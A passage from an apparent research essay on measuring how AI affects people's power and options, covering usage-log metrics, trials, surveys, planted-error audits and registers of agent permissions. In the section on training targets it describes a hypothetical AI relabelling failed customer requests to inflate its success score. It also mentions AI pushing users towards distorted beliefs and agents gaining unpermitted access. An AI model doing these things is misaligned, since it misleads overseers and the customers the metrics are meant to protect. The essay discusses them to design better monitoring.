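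The floor can also fall when customers have lost nothing. Suppose the shop's system starts achieving 2.4 goals per session, perhaps by updating addresses whenever it issues refunds, while the success rate stays at 70%. The floor drops from 1.1 to 0.49 bits, the same as if the success rate had fallen to 50%. It would therefore be sensible to publish the success rate next to the floor.

### Why the floor should not be a training target

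Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor for monitoring AI systems, not for training them, because rewarding a system for its score makes the measurement unreliable. The shop's system might record a customer who failed to get a refund as someone who only wanted to read the refund policy. If it relabelled every failure this way, its success rate would be 100% and its floor about 2.7 bits, without helping any customer. Even without false labels, it could steer people towards easy requests.

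The labels need protection in ordinary use too, since a company that wants a good score has the same incentive. An independent reviewer could ask a sample of customers what they had wanted and compare their answers with the log.

Logs also miss the goals that people have stopped bringing to the system. Suppose the system succeeds 80% of the time with six of the goals and always fails with the other two, such as disputing a charge and reaching a manager. The average success rate is 60%. Once customers give up on those two goals, the success rate in the log rises to 80%. The floor usually rises too, unless the analyst keeps counting the abandoned goals as failures. Low expectations can therefore inflate the results from usage logs, as they can in satisfaction surveys.

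Session logs also don't show whether people reach goals that take longer than a session. A log of language lessons might show that a student finished today's exercises, but not whether they will ever be able to hold a conversation in French.

### Assigning goals in a trial

Researchers could study goals that people no longer bring to the AI system by asking volunteers to pursue them. They could assign each volunteer one of the eight goals at random and give half of the volunteers access to the system. The results would provide estimates of individual power under the AI's actual policy and with the AI withdrawn. If volunteers succeeded with each goal 70% of the time with the system and 50% without it, their individual power would be about 2 bits and 1 bit respectively (with ζ = 2 and no discounting).

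*Who's in Charge?* recommends randomised trials, interviews and studies that follow people over many conversations. Two trials it cites examined how continued AI use affected wellbeing, and neither found clear long-term benefits. Trials of what people can still do without the AI would need a different design. They would have to run for months, because skills fade slowly, and include people who already depend on the system. Volunteers may also try less hard to win a refund they don't really need, which would make the estimates too low.

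### Surveys and official statistics

Surveys can reach people who never use AI but live with its effects. One of the broadest, by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), covered 21 countries and 36 languages and represents 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). UNDP's *A matter of choice*, a presentation that includes some of the results, lists 21,214 respondents, about 1,000 in each country. Interviewers reached most of them by phone between November 2024 and January 2025.

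UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* reports that about 20% of respondents already used AI. In countries below the top level of development, about two-thirds expected to use it in education, health or work. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* adds that half of respondents thought their jobs could be automated, while six in ten expected AI to benefit their employment.

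These answers are about use and expectations. Someone's expectation that AI will create jobs doesn't show whether they could refuse to work with it, find another employer or challenge an automated decision. The survey's questions about people's sense of agency, both now and in a future defined by AI, came closer to measuring power. But they measure how much agency people feel they have now and imagine having later, rather than what they can do.

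Survey researchers have better ways to ask about options. The agricultural index asks people whether they could make a decision if they wanted to. European surveys of living conditions ask households without a car whether they can't afford one or have some other reason, which separates a missing option from a choice. Similar questions about AI might be:

- If software turned down your application for a loan, could you get a person to look at it again? How would you go about it?
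- In the past year, did you want to challenge a decision made by software but not do so? What stopped you?
- If the AI system you use most stopped working for a month, what would you be unable to do?

The follow-up questions matter because people can be wrong about their options. A person who says they could appeal but can't name anyone to contact may not have that option. A survey with enough such questions could supply the data for a deprivation index, including which deprivations affect the same people.

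There is not yet a regular series of official statistics on AI and people's choices. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, is about people and nature, and UNDP's data centre still lists the 2025 survey as its only one on AI. The new report shows that statisticians can add a subject when they consider it important enough. It introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) describes as assessing whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. The least and most developed countries have almost the same average score on this index (0.62 and 0.61), so it captures something that the standard index of health, education and income does not. An index of people's options around AI could be just as informative, but someone would first have to collect the data.

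### What adoption figures leave out

Figures on how many people use AI, and for how much of their work, are easier to collect than any of this. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues against using them to measure lost power because they don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers might have lost control of their software, or they might be building things they could never have built before.

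The *Human Development Report 2025* discusses court software that predicts whether someone will reoffend and makes a recommendation to the judge. The more law, custom or convenience pushes judges to follow the recommendation, the less authority they keep. Two courts that use the software in every case would both have an adoption rate of 100%, even if judges in one regularly overrule it and judges in the other never do.

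Even the rate at which judges overrule the software is ambiguous, since judges who always agree with it may have checked each case and found its answer right. The post suggests testing for "rubber-stamping" by sending human reviewers some cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. If reviewers in one office catch 45 of 50 planted errors and those in another catch 5, the second office has probably handed its decisions to the software.

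A reply to the post points out that this test will mostly catch the failures its designers expect. It may also miss problems in the institution. A reviewer might spot the error but stay silent for fear of liability, or report it to managers who take months to respond. A thorough test would follow each planted error until someone corrected it. This would measure both whether people are paying attention and whether they can still change the outcome.

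The post proposes three other kinds of evidence:

- *Interviews.* Researchers could ask people in a particular job how they use AI and what they still decide for themselves.
- *Predictability.* People have less power over a system if they can't predict the important features of what it will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more control than one who generates many images and picks the best.
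- *Self-reports.* People could simply say whether they feel disempowered.

Users' own reports of losing power are the easiest of these measures to collect but probably the weakest. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them continued to believe them and expressed no regret. Such people would be unlikely to report a loss of power. Predictability is more promising because researchers can test it by comparing people's guesses about what the system will do with what it does. However, people can predict a system without controlling it. For example, a loan applicant may correctly expect an automated lender to reject them but be unable to change the decision.

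Low adoption doesn't guarantee that people have kept their power either. Someone who has never used AI can still lose a job or a loan because of it, and would count as a non-user in the statistics.

### Combining the evidence

The table compares what each source could contribute. The scale and frequency are those of the work described above, where there is any.

| Source | What it could measure | Scale | Frequency | What it misses |
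|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation records | Distorted beliefs, values and actions; signs of reliance | 1.5 million conversations with one product | Continuous, if the company allows it | Options outside the chat |
| Usage logs | The satisfaction floor | Every session with a product, if someone labels the goals | Continuous | Goals people have given up on |
| Trials with assigned goals | Individual power with and without the AI | Probably hundreds of people | Occasional | Most goals, and long-term effects |
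| Surveys | A deprivation index | 21,214 people in 21 countries | One UNDP round so far | Options people wrongly think they have |
| Adoption figures | None of the measures by themselves | Whole countries | Frequent | Whether people can refuse or overrule the AI |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers can still change a decision | One workplace at a time | As often as an auditor likes | Failures nobody thought to test |

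The sources that update continuously belong to the companies that run the AI systems, so the public depends on those companies for early warnings. Surveys are more independent but much slower, so an annual one might miss a whole generation of AI models.

It would be reasonable to use the fast sources to decide where to look and the slow ones to find out what has happened. For instance, if a company's logs showed that people had stopped using its appeals process, surveyors could ask former users why, and testers could file appeals. If the testers' appeals now fail, people have lost an option. If they succeed, people may have stopped appealing because the first decisions improved, or because nobody told them they could appeal.

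### The AI's side of the gap

Measuring the gap also requires a figure for the AI's power, and there is even less data on that than on people's power. The *Human Development Report 2025* says there is "minimal visibility" on how organisations deploy and use AI. Performance tests don't record which accounts, tools and permissions a model's many copies have.

Companies could supply part of this information without new science. They already control which systems an AI agent can log in to, how much money it can spend and whose approval it needs. A public register of these permissions would give researchers a starting point for estimating what the agents could bring about. The register would not include access an agent gained without permission, so researchers would also need the agents' activity logs.

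Song and colleagues' method can estimate effective empowerment from such logs, but subtracting a satisfaction floor from the result would be a mistake because the two measure different things, even though both are in bits. If an AI has 2 bits of one and a person has 1 bit of the other, the power gap between them is not 1 bit.

Conversation records contain some evidence of the AI's power over people, because the AI can influence every decision that a user hands over to it. But a rate per conversation understates the possible combined effect. If 76,000 people a day accept distorted beliefs, each from a different adviser, the errors will partly cancel out, whereas a single model could push them all in the same direction. The number of people who depend on one model therefore matters as well as the rate.

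The most direct way to get a comparable figure would be to give an AI agent the same assigned goals as the volunteers in a trial. If it achieved each of the eight goals 90% of the time, it would have about 2.7 bits of individual power, compared with 2 bits for people using the shop's system and 1 bit for people without it. The agent would need its real permissions during the test, because a test in a sealed copy of the shop would measure only its performance. Using real permissions is acceptable when the goal is to change an address. For more worrying goals, such as emptying a customer's account, researchers would need dummy accounts and the bank's cooperation, and some goals may be impossible to test safely.
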